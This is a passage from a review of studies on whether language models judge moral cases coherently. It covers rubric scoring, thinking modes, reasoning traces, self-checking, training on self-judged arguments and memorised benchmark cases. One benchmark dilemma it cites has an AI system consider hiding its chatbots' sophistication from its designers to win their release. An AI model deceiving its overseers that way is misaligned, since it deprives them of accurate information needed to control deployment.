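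Agreement with people is not a good substitute for coherence. Using it as one would mean concluding from these studies that coherence both rises and falls with capability. Kirgis's result does not show falling coherence, because a model that considers disloyalty a minor fault in every vignette is applying a consistent view, whether or not most Americans share it.

People and models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged 500 short cases and, for some of them, selected the principles behind their verdicts. Three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. The overlap in principles between two judges was the number both selected divided by the number at least one selected. On everyday moral cases,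 it averaged 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people and 0.69 between two of the three leading models.

Machidon and colleagues conclude that models and people rely on different moral grounds. The difference is real but fairly small, since people did not agree much with each other either. The leading models are more strikingly similar to each other, which again shows agreement between models rather than consistency within any one model.

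Their results by model size show that an overall score can mislead. Gemma's agreement with people rose from 79% with 12 billion parameters to 86% with 27 billion. Almost all of the gain came from one of the five kinds of case, in which the model had to say which of two situations was better for overall welfare. Agreement on those cases rose from 51% (about chance) to 88%. Average agreement across the other four kinds was 85% at both sizes, and on questions of justice it fell from 81% to 73% with the larger model. GaMS, a family of Slovene-centred models based on Gemma, agreed with people 80% of the time at both sizes.

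### Scoring an argument against a rubric

A model's arguments can be good even when most people would reject its verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores a model's reasoning, whatever verdict the model reaches. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas. Each rubric lists at least 20 points that a good answer should include or avoid. In one dilemma, an AI system considers hiding how sophisticated its mental health chatbots are so that its designers will agree to release them. One criterion is whether the answer considers the system's obligations to the patients who will rely on it.

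Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for a critical point. The score is the share of the total weight that a response earns by including the good points and avoiding the bad ones. Suppose a rubric had four criteria, with weights of 3, 2, 1 and −3. A response that met the first and third criteria and avoided the fault would earn 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 of the 9 available points, or 78%.

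An AI model, GPT-OSS 120B, decided whether each response met each criterion. Its decisions matched a human expert's about as well as a second expert's did, so the automated marking is probably not the test's main weakness.

The test is less good at separating strong answers from each other. For 30 of the dilemmas, the researchers asked experts to write reasoning of low, medium and high quality. *Notes on MoReBench*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rubrics separated bad reasoning from good but distinguished poorly between medium and high quality. The experts' best texts, which were around 500 words long, scored only 53% to 55%. The final answers of the 14 models in the main comparison averaged 72%, but they were also longer and so had more chances to mention a point on the rubric. Small differences between good models may therefore reflect how much they cover rather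 than how well they reason.

### Which model sizes scored highest

Chiu and colleagues expected the largest model in each family to do best. They scored reasoning traces and final answers separately on the 500 dilemmas they planned to make public.

| Family, from largest to smallest | Reasoning trace (%) | Final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | 61.3, 64.0, 60.9 | 73.2, 75.6, 72.3 |
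| Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.9, 57.1 | 65.5, 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash, Flash-Lite | 36.1, 41.4, 36.6 | 74.3, 75.0, 71.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, 20B | 50.8, 57.7 | 69.9, 71.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, 30B | 69.8, 70.3 | 77.6, 75.4 |

The largest model did not have the best reasoning traces in any family. It did have the best final answers in the Claude and Qwen3 families, although the paper's appendix describes the smaller models as ahead on final answers too. Final answers are the better basis for comparing sizes, because the traces of closed models are often only summaries. On final answers, the largest model trailed the best in its family by at most 2.4 points, or led the next best by at most 2.2. The results show no consistent advantage for large or small models.

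Chiu and colleagues suggest that small models mention more of the listed points in their traces because they write out steps that large models can carry out internally. Trace length fits this explanation in the Claude, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, where the smaller model wrote the longer trace. It fits the other families less well, since GPT-5 nano wrote the longest traces in its family but had the lowest score, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote shorter traces than the larger Pro but scored higher.

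To correct for length, the researchers multiplied each model's score by 1,000 and divided it by the average number of characters in its responses. The largest model then scored highest in four of the five families. But this correction rewards brevity so heavily that the corrected scores are weak evidence about reasoning. A trace of 100 characters that earned 10% of the points would get a corrected score of 100. Claude Opus 4.1, whose traces averaged 1,272 characters, scored below average before the correction but ranked first among all 14 models after it.

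Skill in mathematics and coding did not predict the scores well either. Chiu and colleagues compared the scores with a mathematics test, a coding test, a broad test of expert knowledge and a ranking based on users' preferences. The correlations ran from −0.25 to 0.22 for traces and from −0.12 to 0.43 for final answers. The researchers conclude that these measures cannot predict moral reasoning well, but 14 models are too few to establish that. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.8. The sample also included only capable reasoning models, and leaving out weaker models makes a relationship harder to detect.

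Size mattered more when models had to argue from a particular theory. On 150 further dilemmas, the researchers told models to reason as a follower of one of five theories would, such as Kant's ethics of duty or Bentham's utilitarianism. GPT-5's final answers scored 79%, GPT-5 mini's 78% and GPT-5 nano's 72%. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 scored almost the same, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Following an assigned theory is closer to principle-verdict consistency than listing considerations is, but the models did not choose the theory.

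The main scores are even weaker evidence of coherence, because the rubrics grade each answer separately and allow either conclusion. In the researchers' check, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions about the same cases, and the two sets scored about the same. Accepting either conclusion is a strength in a test of argument, since thoughtful people disagree about these dilemmas. But a model could get high marks for arguing well for telling the truth in one wording of a case and for lying in another.

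### Whether the rubrics were too narrow

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the rubrics made models look worse than they are. Writing an open-ended answer involves selecting and organising points, so a point may be missing for good reason. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write rubrics, as the experts had done. The rubrics by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the experts' criteria by weight. Those by four older models with 3 to 8 billion parameters covered 81% to 86%.

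The small models' open-ended answers to the same cases scored 54% to 58%, compared with 68% to 72% for the three leading models. The small models have evidently learned most of the relevant considerations but include fewer of them in their answers. Size may not explain the gap, because the small models also belong to earlier generations. Among the small models, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

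Zhu and Lazar also criticized the wording of the rubrics. The experts were told to list points that most good answers would include, but many of their criteria required one specific argument. In a case about someone hesitating over medication, one criterion required the answer to explain that refusing would leave the therapist unsure how to proceed. The reworded version requires only that the answer address the practical implications of refusing, including later treatment. GPT-5.4 proposed such changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them. Together they rewrote 44% of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

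Part of this rise was inevitable, because a broader criterion is easier to meet. The critique is still reasonable where a criterion required an argument that many good answers would leave out. But GPT-5.4 is strict about what counts as too narrow. In a separate check, it rejected 48% of the experts' criteria and 31% of those written by AI models. The higher scores show that models cover the general considerations well, but not that they weigh them well. An answer that mentions a consideration briefly may now get the same credit as one that works through it.

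The reanalysis does not overturn the finding about size. Its changes raised every model's score by between 16.8 and 20.8 points, so they did not give large models an advantage.

| Model | Original rubrics (%) | Rewritten rubrics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 71.4 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |

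The two Qwen models scored about the same under both sets of rubrics, although one has 44 times as many parameters. The newer Gemini model scored lower than the older one under both. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the small models' results are in tension with the idea that capability rises with scale, and suggest that fine-tuning may determine how well a model organises what it already knows. The rewriting narrowed the range of scores from 11.7 points to 7.6, which makes any remaining effect of size harder to detect.

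High scores may also depend on test cases that already point out the morally relevant facts. *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two experiments by Daniel Kilov and colleagues. On standard vignettes, GPT-4o did better than non-experts on four of five aspects of moral competence. On new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

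Zhu and Lazar treat consistency between a model's recommendation and its own weighing of the considerations as a separate part of moral reasoning. They accept that the rubrics cannot test this consistency, because testing it would require checking each answer for fallacies and checking whether its conclusion agrees with its argument.

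## Thinking switched on and off, and what reasoning traces show

The results so far do not settle whether reasoning makes a model more coherent. Thinking raised the GPT-5.4 models' scores on the value ladders but had little effect on those of three other models, and Grok 4.1's answers contradicted each other less under negation when it could reason first. Reasoning also brought smaller models closer to average human choices, though that is agreement with people rather than coherence.

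### Five models in two modes

Madur published the cleanest comparison in May 2026. Five models judged 100 scenarios with thinking off and on, with no change to their weights. The scenarios included trolley problems, violations of values such as loyalty, and current controversies such as predictive policing. There were also ten pairs of paraphrases and ten sets of three cases that differed only in a demographic detail, such as nationality or occupation. For each scenario, the model chose one of two verdicts, then one of six labels for the ethical theory behind its answer. Madur took the majority of three answers in each mode and compared the two modes.

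| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed (%) | Ethical theory changed (%) | Matching paraphrase pairs, off / on (of 10) | Demographic sets with differing verdicts, off / on (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1 | 9 | 10 / 9 | 1 / 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6 | 11 | 9 / 9 | 2 / 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1 | 10 | 9 / 9 | 1 / 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 912 | 8 | 19 | 10 / 9 | 3 / 1 |
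| Qwen3.5 397B | 2,639 | 9 | 15 | 10 / 10 | 2 / 1 |

A changed verdict does not show which mode is more coherent, because the change could remove a contradiction or create one. In all five models, thinking changed the theory more often than the verdict, and Madur infers that reasoning tends to relabel the rationale rather than alter the conclusion. But when Madur repeated the same question in the same mode, the theory varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and the verdict on 0 to 7. Taking the majority of three answers removes only part of this noise. Because there are six theory labels and only two verdicts, the theory would probably change more often even if thinking had no effect.

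The paraphrase and demographic tests do measure coherence, but ten items are too few to establish much. Claude and DeepSeek each fell from ten matching pairs with thinking off to nine with it on. A model that contradicts itself on 10% of paraphrases in both modes would match on all ten pairs 35% of the time and on exactly nine 39% of the time, so the drop could easily be chance. A perfect score is also weak evidence of coherence, since a model that contradicted itself on 26% of pairs would still get one about 5% of the time. A researcher would need roughly 430 pairs in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in contradictions from 10% to 5%, if the two samples were independent.

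The demographic results look better, with inconsistency falling in three models and rising in none. Madur recommends thinking mode for uses where fairness matters. Across all five models, though, the number of inconsistent sets fell only from nine to five out of 50. The details that varied also included age and criminal history, which can be morally relevant, so not every difference is a contradiction.

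The amount of reasoning varied 80-fold between models. Claude reasoned for only a sentence or two, so its steady verdicts are little evidence of what long reasoning would do. The two models that reasoned longest changed the most verdicts, but Gemini wrote over six times as much as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer. Gemini's lower setting still allows a little reasoning, which may have narrowed the difference between its two modes.

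### Agreement between the five models

Madur's main finding is about agreement between models, not coherence within any one of them. Madur measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when all the models agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on.

With thinking off, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios, and at least one disagreed on the other 21. On those 21, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten when thinking was on. Madur treats this increase as suggestive, because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

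The selection of scenarios is also a problem. Madur selected these 21 because the models disagreed on them with thinking off, and some of that disagreement was probably chance. A second run with thinking still off would therefore probably show more agreement on the 21 and a few new splits among the 79 that had been unanimous. With thinking on, the models did split on four of the 79. Across all the scenarios, the share of pairs in agreement rose from about 90% to 91%.

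### Responsibility and scarce kidneys

Thinking can also change one moral judgment without changing a related decision. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested seven models with thinking on and off on cases in which two patients need the same kidney. Patient B has a history, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness, and Patient A does not. The models rated B's responsibility for the behaviour, for the illness and for losing the transplant. In related cases, they decided whether to give the kidney to A, to B or to one of them at random.

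Five of the seven models rated Patient B as more responsible with thinking on than with it off. Ratings from Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash rose by more than 0.7 points on a five-point scale, while those from Claude Opus and Gemini Flash-Lite hardly moved or fell slightly. But in both modes, the models overwhelmingly chose between the patients at random, whereas 67.6% of human participants gave the kidney to Patient A.

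Hosseini and colleagues argue that the models are internally consistent, although the gap in the paper's title looks like a contradiction between principle and verdict. The models rated the unfairness of allocating a kidney by past behaviour at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. The researchers also read the traces of models that held B highly responsible but still chose at random. In most traces, the model acknowledged B's responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment. A trace can include a reason that played no part in the choice, but the separate fairness ratings are consistent with the reason given in these traces.

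The argument is convincing because someone can consistently believe that a driver's recklessness caused a crash and that the ambulance crew should not treat the driver last. The models would contradict themselves only if they also held that people should bear the consequences of harms they cause themselves. Thinking therefore moved the models' ratings of responsibility closer to people's without making them noticeably more or less coherent.

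### Reasoning-trained models and ordinary ones

Comparisons between reasoning-trained models and ordinary ones are harder to interpret, because the models often differ in other ways. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning and ordinary models from six developers on 27 trolley problems from a popular website. Some are classic and others absurd, such as a choice between a cat and five lobsters. The researchers posed each problem in ten ways, once with no moral guidance and nine times with an instruction to follow an outlook such as utilitarianism, family loyalty or obedience to the law.

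| Models compared | What differs besides the developer's settings |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3, each in two modes | Nothing else, if the weights are the same |
| DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 | Reasoning training, and the trace that R1 writes |
| OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and o4-mini, and GPT-4o | Training and the trace, and probably size and design |
| Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini | Size |

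None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning training, because none compares a reasoning-trained model with its trace switched off to the ordinary model it came from. The Grok pair is especially unclear, because one table in the paper lists Grok 3 as the reasoning model and another lists Grok 3 Mini.

Ding and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more decisive and can move them further from human opinion. They measured decisiveness by how often a model pulled the lever, although refusing to pull it is just as decisive. In the matched comparisons, Qwen and Gemini pulled the lever 7 percentage points more often with reasoning on. The researchers asked each question only once, and if those figures come from the prompts without moral guidance, the difference is about two of the 27 problems.

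The evidence that reasoning makes models diverge from people is even weaker. The paper reports that reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet's agreement with public votes, but the figures printed beside this claim show agreement rising from 56% to 59%. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for public support for sacrificing oneself to save five people, 38% in the table of votes and 82% in the text. Even a clear divergence from people would not mean that a model had become less coherent.

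One of their measures, how often a model's explanation contradicted its own answer, does bear on coherence. This happened in 8% of answers given without moral guidance, 5% with utilitarian guidance and 14% with deontological guidance. In the deontological answers, models often stated that one must never harm the innocent and then decided by the number of lives at stake. The researchers say reasoning makes justifications more coherent, but in their main results they break down these contradictions by moral outlook rather than by type of model.

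Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MM-MoralBench*, compared three vision-language models with their thinking variants. Given pictures of everyday scenes with speech bubbles, the models judged whether the behaviour was wrong, named the moral value it violated, and chose between an acceptable and an unacceptable thing for the character to say.

| Model | Judging the behaviour, ordinary / thinking (% correct) | Naming the value | Choosing what to say |
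|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 69.3 / 65.4 | 55.3 / 63.3 | 63.9 / 57.0 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 63.7 / 69.4 | 50.8 / 58.9 | 54.8 / 58.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 69.2 / 66.3 | 59.3 / 63.2 | 66.0 / 65.8 |

All three thinking variants were better at naming the value, but two were worse at judging the behaviour, so identifying the relevant principle evidently does not guarantee a better verdict. These scores measure agreement with the researchers' answers, not coherence. A thinking variant may also have different weights from the ordinary model, in addition to writing a trace.

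Yan and colleagues blame some of the errors on overthinking. In one picture, a man on a train says that he will take the seat next to a woman. The ordinary Qwen3-VL 8B correctly labels this acceptable. The thinking variant's trace starts with the observation that nothing in the picture is clearly immoral, moves to a possible predatory motive, returns to the idea that this is a normal social interaction, and ends with "morally wrong". When the three thinking variants judged behaviour, their traces were 20% to 44% longer for wrong answers than for right ones. That does not show that long traces cause errors, because a confusing picture could lead to both a long trace and a wrong answer.

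### How a trace can remove or add contradictions

In the earlier example, a doctor tells a patient that a scan is clear when it shows a tumour. A model that answers immediately may call the lie wrong when the story is told in the third person and acceptable when the doctor tells it as "I". If the model reasons first, it may write that the two versions differ only in who is speaking, and then give the same verdict on both. It may also apply the principle it stated earlier, that doctors must never lie to patients.

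The trace can just as easily make the verdicts on two versions of a case differ. In one version, the model may begin with the patient's right to know and conclude that the doctor was wrong to lie. In the other, it may begin with the patient's distress, weigh the outcomes and excuse the lie. Both arguments can be sensible even though the verdicts conflict. A chance remark early in a long trace can also change the conclusion. A model that answers with a single letter has fewer steps at which its answer could change.

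The best evidence that recalling a principle helps comes from experiments that test models' choices rather than their moral judgments. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied two open models, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1, whose choices under pressure departed from their own moral judgments. Before choosing, a model either reasoned about what was at stake or, as a control, restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. Both tasks had the same token limit, so length alone should not explain any difference in their effects.

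Compared with the control, moral reasoning cut the share of choices that broke a norm by 28% in OLMo 3 and 70% in Llama 3.1. In OLMo 3, naming the norm accounted for about a third of this effect, although the estimate ranges from 18% to 64%. The reduction was about the same size when the researchers removed the pressure, so the reasoning seems to have discouraged norm-breaking in general. Moral reasoning brought the models' choices closer to their judgments, but the researchers had explicitly asked for it, and a model in ordinary thinking mode may use its trace for something else.

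### Models that check their own verdicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether reasoning models give more consistent verdicts on everyday conflicts. They gave o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ 32B a sample of 1,200 Reddit dilemmas, most of them reworded, and varied the instructions. The models' verdicts flipped in 19.4% of cases, from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ.

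The researchers conclude that reasoning does not make verdicts more stable. They compare the 19.4% with results for ordinary models, which changed 22% to 28% of their verdicts when the instructions changed and 12.4% when the story was reworded. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the 22% to 28% comes from only the 100 unaltered dilemmas in the sample, and the 12.4% comes from the full set, where verdicts flip less easily.

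A better comparison is with the ordinary models' results on all 1,200 dilemmas, where two sets of structured instructions led to different verdicts 32.4% of the time. If the 19.4% figure measures the same kind of change, the reasoning models were considerably steadier. That is uncertain, because an appendix lists only 168 flips for all the reasoning models together, while 19.4% of 1,200 dilemmas for four models would be about 930. The reasoning models also differed from the ordinary ones in other ways, so even a clear advantage would not show that reasoning was the cause.

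Van Nuenen and Sachdeva searched the reasoning traces for passages in which a model re-checked its conclusion against the facts, reconsidered its first view or tried another interpretation. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the traces, and its labels matched those of human raters 87% of the time on whether such checking was present. It found checking in 45.8% of traces from the three models whose traces were available.

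Models were less consistent when they checked their verdicts. When a model checked its verdict under all three sets of instructions, the three verdicts matched 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never checked. QwQ checked most often, in 63% of its traces, and was the least stable of the reasoning models. The researchers describe its reasoning as performative, with repeated interjections of "but wait" that did not lead it to a settled view.

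This could mean that checking makes verdicts less stable, but hard cases could also cause both the checking and the flips in verdict. The invented figures below cover 1,200 dilemmas, half easy and half hard. In both halves, checking makes matching verdicts more likely.

| Dilemmas | Without checking, verdicts that match | With checking, verdicts that match |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 459 of 540 (85%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
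| Hard | 36 of 120 (30%) | 168 of 480 (35%) |
| All | 495 of 660 (75%) | 222 of 540 (41%) |

Checking helps by 5 percentage points in each half but appears very harmful in the totals, because the model does most of its checking on hard dilemmas, where its verdicts are unstable anyway. The totals are close to the real 76.2% and 37.9%, so those real figures could occur whether checking helps, does nothing or does harm.

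Other results in the study support the hard-cases explanation. When one model checked its verdict on a dilemma, the others checked theirs on the same dilemma 85.2% of the time, which suggests that the dilemma prompts the checking. Models also agreed with each other far less on dilemmas that prompted a lot of checking (24.6% compared with 81.7%). The ordinary models, which wrote no reasoning traces, flipped their verdicts more often on dilemmas where repeated runs had already given mixed verdicts.

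To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to control whether the model re-checks its verdict. They could have it judge the same dilemmas several times, tell it to re-check in half of the runs, and compare how often the verdicts match between the two halves. A control task of the same length, like the one in *Principled Under Pressure*, would show whether any difference came from the checking or just from the extra text.

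### Switching ethical theories within one answer

A model might also contradict itself within a single trace. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, describe a doctor deciding whether to break a patient's confidence to prevent harm. One model might weigh the consequences throughout, while another might begin with a duty of confidentiality, move on to what a good person would do and end with harms and benefits. Both might approve of the disclosure, so you couldn't see the difference from their verdicts alone.

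The researchers asked GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the case from several perspectives, and reach a judgment. The prompt required these visible steps; they were not the models' own thinking-mode traces. For each step, GPT-OSS 120B divided 100 points among five ethical theories, and the researchers treated the theory with the most points as dominant.

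The dominant theory changed between consecutive steps 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, and only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers kept the same theory throughout. If the theory were picked at random at each step, it would change 80% of the time and stay the same throughout in fewer than 1% of answers, so the models were much steadier than chance.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the reasoning shifted. The leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change in emphasis could put another theory ahead. The third step of the instructions also encouraged switching because it called for several perspectives, and all three models moved towards utilitarianism in that step.

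A person can also give weight to duties, character and consequences without contradicting themselves. Three human annotators judged 94.4% of the changes of theory to be logically justified. They rated the overall coherence of the answers at about 81 out of 100 whether or not the theory changed. GPT-OSS rated answers that switched theories as less coherent, but the researchers had told it to score switching between 20 and 50 and consistency between 80 and 100. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its ratings are therefore not independent evidence.

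Another experiment tested whether models do better when they must keep to one theory. Six OpenAI models answered 100 scenarios with or without the four steps, and with a theory they chose or one they were assigned.

| | Free choice of theory (% correct) | One assigned theory (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 60.8 | 53.4 |
| No set steps | 53.8 | 54.0 |

Reasoning in steps improved accuracy only when the models could draw on several theories. But accuracy here measures agreement with the test's labels, not coherence. The assigned-theory scores are also averages over all five theories, including ones the model would not have chosen. In the main experiment, answers in which the model chose to keep to one theory were slightly more accurate than answers that switched theories at every step (63.8% compared with 61.8%).

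Models did give way to counterarguments more often when their answers switched between theories. The researchers took 20 answers that kept to one theory and 20 that did not, and argued against each in three ways. The models changed or modified their position in 68.3% of attempts on the consistent answers and 88.3% of attempts on the others. The difference was largest for arguments that appealed to consequences, where the rates were 40% and 80%. The sample is small, and the 120 attempts are not independent because each answer was challenged three times. Hard cases could again explain the pattern, since a model may be more likely both to use several theories and to change its mind when there are strong considerations on both sides.

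Madur's data can also be used to check whether the theory a model names is the one its trace uses. Madur counted words in the traces associated with each theory, such as "categorical imperative". By this measure, the named theory matched the trace at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, but only 58% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. The low scores are poor evidence of inconsistency. Only 25 of Claude's 286 traces contained any of the words, partly because Claude tends to describe moral ideas without naming a theory. The Claude and GPT-5.5 traces were also summaries of the reasoning, whereas the DeepSeek and Qwen traces were complete.

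### A model trained on its own moral arguments

Moral arguments lack the checkable answers that reasoning training usually relies on. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study from October 2026, instead rewarded a model for arguments that the model itself judged to be good. The researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that, in each one, no action could satisfy both of two conflicting duties. A small Gemma 4 model, called 4B in the paper, wrote eight arguments for each prompt from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training made it more likely to write arguments like the winners.

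The model became more decisive after training. On ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice, swapping the two options reversed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. When people asked for advice, its share of indirect answers fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. It used "must" and "should" more often and devoted less of its answers to reasons and concessions. This happened under all five ethical theories, so the model had learned a way of arguing rather than a particular moral view.

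After training, however, the model accepted the user's framing slightly more often, and it still frequently took both sides of the same conflict, depending on who told the story. Its accuracy on a test of the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The gain in consistency did not extend to the closely related task of judging which of two human-written arguments was better. Swapping the arguments changed the model's preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

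The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one from the most readily available premises, usually the user's. They did not test this directly, but the result of a variation on the training is consistent with it. In the main version, they rewarded only the visible answer, and the hidden reasoning became shorter. When they also trained the hidden reasoning, the model thought for longer on requests for advice and accepted the user's framing 5.8 percentage points more often than the main version did. They ran each version only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

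Model size had a clearer effect than this training on how consistently models judged arguments. The untrained 4B model failed to reach a firm preference in 33.5% of pairs, mostly because its preference changed with the order of the arguments, compared with 10.7% for a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters. When they did reach a firm preference, the two models agreed with people about equally often, at 78.5% and 80.4% respectively. However, judging arguments is not the same as judging what is right.

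Four worked examples in the prompt, chosen to encourage direct verdicts, made the untrained model even more consistent than the training did. With these examples, swapping the options reversed only 2.1% of its verdicts on the ambiguous dilemmas, and the model took both sides of a conflict less often, in 26.8% of cases. But it also accepted the user's framing in 29% of requests for advice, up from 5.2%.

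## Memorised cases, tests at their ceiling and confounded comparisons

Several of the tests described so far use famous cases, such as the runaway trolley, that almost certainly appear in the models' training data. This contamination usually raises scores on accuracy tests, but it can raise or lower scores on coherence tests, depending on how researchers vary the case.

### How a remembered answer affects coherence

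Suppose a model's training data contains thousands of discussions of a trolley that will kill five workers unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one, and most conclude that pulling the lever is permissible. A researcher rewords the case ten times, turning the trolley into a tram and the workers into engineers, and the model answers "permissible" every time. The researcher then tries ten wordings of an unfamiliar case, in which a dam operator can divert a flood from five campers towards one, and the model answers "permissible" only five times. Its consistent verdicts about the trolley came from a memorised answer rather than a principle about saving the greater number, so they are a poor guide to how it will judge other cases.

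Suppose the researcher reverses the trolley case, so the trolley is heading for one worker and the lever would send it towards five. The model still answers "permissible". It has also stated that one should save as many people as possible, so the researcher records a clash between principle and verdict. But the model may have no conflicting moral view. It repeated its answer to the original case. In the dam case, where it has no stock answer, it might follow the principle if the numbers were reversed.

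*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) reports a similar result. GPT-4o mini answered "Yes" to every version of the trolley question, including one that reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No". A general habit of answering "Yes" probably doesn't explain this, because the model nearly always answered "No" to three versions of a question about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The model seems to associate "Yes" with the trolley case itself, whatever the wording. It may have memorised that answer, but it could also have judged the case afresh and overlooked the reversed meanings.

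A model can also recall a verdict only when the case is worded a certain way. Reddit dilemmas come with the community's verdicts, and a model that learned a verdict along with the original post might repeat it for that post but not for a third-person retelling. The flip rate would then partly measure the difference between recalling a verdict and forming one, and the model would look less coherent than it is on unfamiliar material.

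A model may answer differently when a prompt names a famous case than when it describes the case. When Himmelreich wrote "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered "Yes" 14% of the time and refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. When the prompt described the events instead, it answered "Yes" every time. Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for personal advice, but the described version also asked "Should I", so the name must have contributed. Most of the gap comes from refusals and unclear answers, since only about 17% of the replies to the named case were "No".

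### Seventy-nine unanimous verdicts

With thinking off, all five models in Madur's comparison of thinking modes gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. One was the trolley problem, where every model judged pulling the lever permissible on utilitarian grounds. Madur warns that textbooks, blogs and research papers discuss many of the scenarios, and that all five models have almost certainly trained on these discussions. The models may have memorised the consensus among philosophers.

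Either memory or reasoning would explain both the unanimous verdicts and the disagreement on the other 21 scenarios, which include footbridge cases, harmless taboos and the torture of a suspect to find a ticking bomb. Philosophers disagree about these cases, so a model that draws on their writing has no single answer to repeat, and a model that worked through the considerations would find strong ones on both sides. The models' explanations don't show whether they used memory or reasoning, because the standard reason usually appears next to the standard verdict in the training data. Similar fine-tuning could also lead five models to agree about cases that none of them had seen.

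Haas, Bridgers and Manzin use the term "facsimile problem" for the broader difficulty that a model may imitate reasoning without genuine understanding. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need unfamiliar cases with the same structure as the 79. Madur's own scenarios are now public, and Madur advises against treating later models' performance on them as evidence from unseen cases.

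### Memory that grows with size

Contamination could also produce a false trend with scale. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues note in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) that larger models have a greater capacity to memorise text word for word. Suppose that two models contradict themselves on 20% of paraphrase pairs when a case is new to them, and never when they recall a stock answer. If the small model recalls stock answers for a quarter of the famous cases and the large model for three quarters, the small model will contradict itself on 15% of the pairs from those cases and the large model on 5%, even though they are equally consistent on new cases.

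| Cases | Share of the test (%) | Small model's contradictions (%) | Large model's contradictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Famous | 60 | 15 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 17 | 11 |

The large model appears to contradict itself a third less often, although both models are equally inconsistent on new cases. If the test instead changed the famous cases in ways that should change the verdict, the large model could look worse because it has memorised the originals better.

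*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 collections of moral test cases and finds that 27 are linked by reuse or imitation. It traces most of the collections to three sources, which rely mainly on Reddit and paid online workers. One is ETHICS, a set of about 130,000 examples that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. MMLU, the exam that Mazeika and colleagues used to rank models by capability, is among the tests that draw on ETHICS. A developer who removes ETHICS from the training data may therefore leave many of its cases in, because they also appear in other tests.

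*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) found that 66 of 69 studies of models' moral competence used fixed cases, which makes this kind of leakage hard to avoid. Only 28 of the studies assessed whether a model's judgments were consistent.

### Scores on the older tests

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) warned in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that models were starting to reach the maximum score on benchmarks of moral values, and that contamination threatened to invalidate the results.

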